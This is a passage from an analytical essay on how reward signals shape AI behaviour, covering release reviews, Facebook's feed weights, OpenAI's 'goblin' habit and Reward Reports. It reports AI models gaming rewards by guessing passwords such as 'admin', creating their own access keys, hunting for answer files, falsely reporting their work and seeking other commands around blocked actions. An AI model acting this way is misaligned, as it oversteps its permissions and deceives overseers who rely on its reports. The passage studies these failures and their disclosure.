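Experts can instead review the finished model and decide whether the company may release it. They can notice faults that are too slight to matter in one reply but troubling over a long conversation. Their verdict is also more independent, because the model hasn't been trained to satisfy it. This suits ethics boards, whose verdicts usually cover a whole project. But the review comes late and may give developers little idea of what to fix. If a reviewer says only that the model feels slightly off, engineers have to investigate further.

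A release review protects users only if it can stop the release. In April, OpenAI let good results elsewhere outweigh its testers' doubts and released the update, much as a composite reward can let high scores on some components offset a low score on another. Its new policy is closer to giving such doubts a veto. It is hard to judge how many good updates a veto would block, because OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The testers were the company's own model designers, so the episode is evidence about expert judgement, not about an independent ethics panel.

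Other developers have blocked releases on different grounds. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A model's cybersecurity skill is easier to measure than whether it is too eager to please.

Developers can use expert review both in training and before release, but the release review should include cases, and preferably reviewers, that played no part in training. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the A/B test.

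### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's news feed is a comparison case with known weights. Its formula ranked existing posts to determine which ones people saw, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to write new text.

From 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as worth five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on internal documents. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed that the post had made a stronger impression. On these two signals alone, a post with 30 angry reactions would outscore one with 100 likes by 150 points to 100.

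Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that the newspaper's headline is misleading, because Facebook gave "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" the same extra weight as "angry".

Nieman Lab (2021) reports in its summary of the investigation that one employee had asked whether the new weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

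Facebook's penalties for bad posts also failed for the highest-scoring posts. The company could halve a post's score to push it down the feed, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed near the top even after the cut. A veto would have removed these posts from the ranking. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that a multiplier let live video count for up to 600 times as much as other media until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which Facebook capped the multiplier at 60.

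Facebook reduced the weight on angry reactions and eventually set it to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site was unaffected.

Facebook's change is more direct evidence about a weight than OpenAI's explanation, because Facebook changed a known weight and observed the effect. But the published accounts don't give the size of the improvements or enough detail to rule out other causes. The result also may not apply to chatbots. A ranking formula can reorder the same posts as soon as a weight changes, but a language model keeps what it has learned until developers retrain or replace it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a model kept guessing even after the weight on brevity had fallen to zero.

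### A reward that spread beyond its setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another odd habit to a reward, this time with more evidence. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew in later versions.

"Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style, produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks without either word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures.

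The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's outputs as examples in later training. Developers who set different weights for different domains could have the same problem. A reward for a friendly manner in education, for instance, could affect how the model talks to patients, even if the developer never uses that reward on medical prompts.

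OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. The comparison of matched outputs makes this explanation stronger than the one for sycophancy. But OpenAI doesn't report training otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown.

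A reward can also cover text that developers meant to leave out. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. Such grading could teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable while still misbehaving. OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer broadly agreed, writing that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the added concern about deploying the affected models.

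### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

Developers also report reward hacking in system cards, which cover a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a fault in the environments where the model practised using a computer through its graphical interface.

Some tasks opened on a login screen but didn't supply a password. Training rewarded attempts that got past the screen, so the model learned to guess common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases it created new access keys for itself. Anthropic's staff noticed this through manual review fairly early in the training run.

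They then built a test from environments where the problem had not appeared during training. All the production Claude models they tested tried to guess credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the restrictions in about 20 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 hacked the reward in other ways, such as searching for answer files, about 15 per cent of the time.

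An audit of all the computer-use environments found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training and added others that discourage hacking. It had tested the original environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes, and it hadn't rechecked them after improving its tests.

Anthropic also used automated classifiers to look for misconduct across training. The table shows the main results.

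| Behaviour | Training episodes measured | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward | A large group of coding environments | About 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Attempts to cheat | Environments shared with recent models | About 20% | Up to about 28% |
| False reports about its own work | Environments shared with earlier models | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% |
| Searching for or using forbidden credentials | Environments used since the earliest model compared | None found | Below 0.01% |

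Mythos 5.1's rate on the credentials measure was 0.43 per cent when Anthropic included its full training mix, with newer environments, and counted attempts the model abandoned. The near-zero figure in the table therefore depends heavily on which environments Anthropic counted. The 0.06 per cent figure is similarly limited because it covers coding but not the computer-use tasks where the audit found many loopholes. The classifier also counts only the cheating it detects.

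The card doesn't list the components or weights of Anthropic's reward, so outsiders can't tell whether other scores outweighed a penalty for unauthorised access or the affected tasks had no such penalty. Raising the penalty's weight might help in the first case, but in the second the penalty would first have to be added.

Adding human preferences may not repair a bad outcome measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes earlier Anthropic research in which learning to hack rewards greatly increased deception and sabotage of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The overview also describes how the team behind the Qwen models blocked some actions on GitHub and found that its agents looked for other commands to get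 around the block.

One approach that worked better in Anthropic's research was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The model could then exploit a loophole without learning to disobey instructions. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in the protection it gives. The approach may limit the spread of bad behaviour, but it leaves in place a reward that doesn't measure what the developer wanted.

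### Reward Reports

These cases became public because a developer chose to explain a fault or, at Facebook, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes more regular disclosure through a Reward Report, which records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would show that they were wrong. The designers update the report as the system and its effects change.

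Gilbert and colleagues argue that successive model cards, each describing a model at its release, wouldn't be enough. A company can change the model behind a product while the product looks the same to its users, and people's reactions to the model can become data for the next version. They wrote examples for BlenderBot 3 (a Meta chatbot), a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control, and set up a public collection that others could contribute to.

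No major AI developer appears to publish the equivalent for a commercial chatbot. Research papers such as *Llama 2* give formulas for particular training runs but don't record how a product's rewards change afterwards. System cards contain far more about testing than about rewards. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, for example, explains in general terms that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change between the training summary in Anthropic's November card and those for earlier models.

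Some cards have change logs, but the entries mainly correct or clarify the document. Entries in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarify how its alignment tests relate to training, and entries in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 correct figure labels and test settings. A Reward Report's log would instead record that a developer had added a signal, changed a weight or dropped an assumption.

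A company may also disclose less in one system card than in the last. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A standard set of questions would make such omissions easier to spot, though companies could still decline to answer.

Companies may not want to reveal exact weights to competitors, and the weights would be hard to interpret without the scales of the scores. A Reward Report without them could still have been useful before the GPT-4o update. It could have recorded that OpenAI was adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that it expected a thumbs-down to indicate a bad answer, and that a rise in flattery would be evidence against this assumption. The expert testers would then have known to look for flattery.
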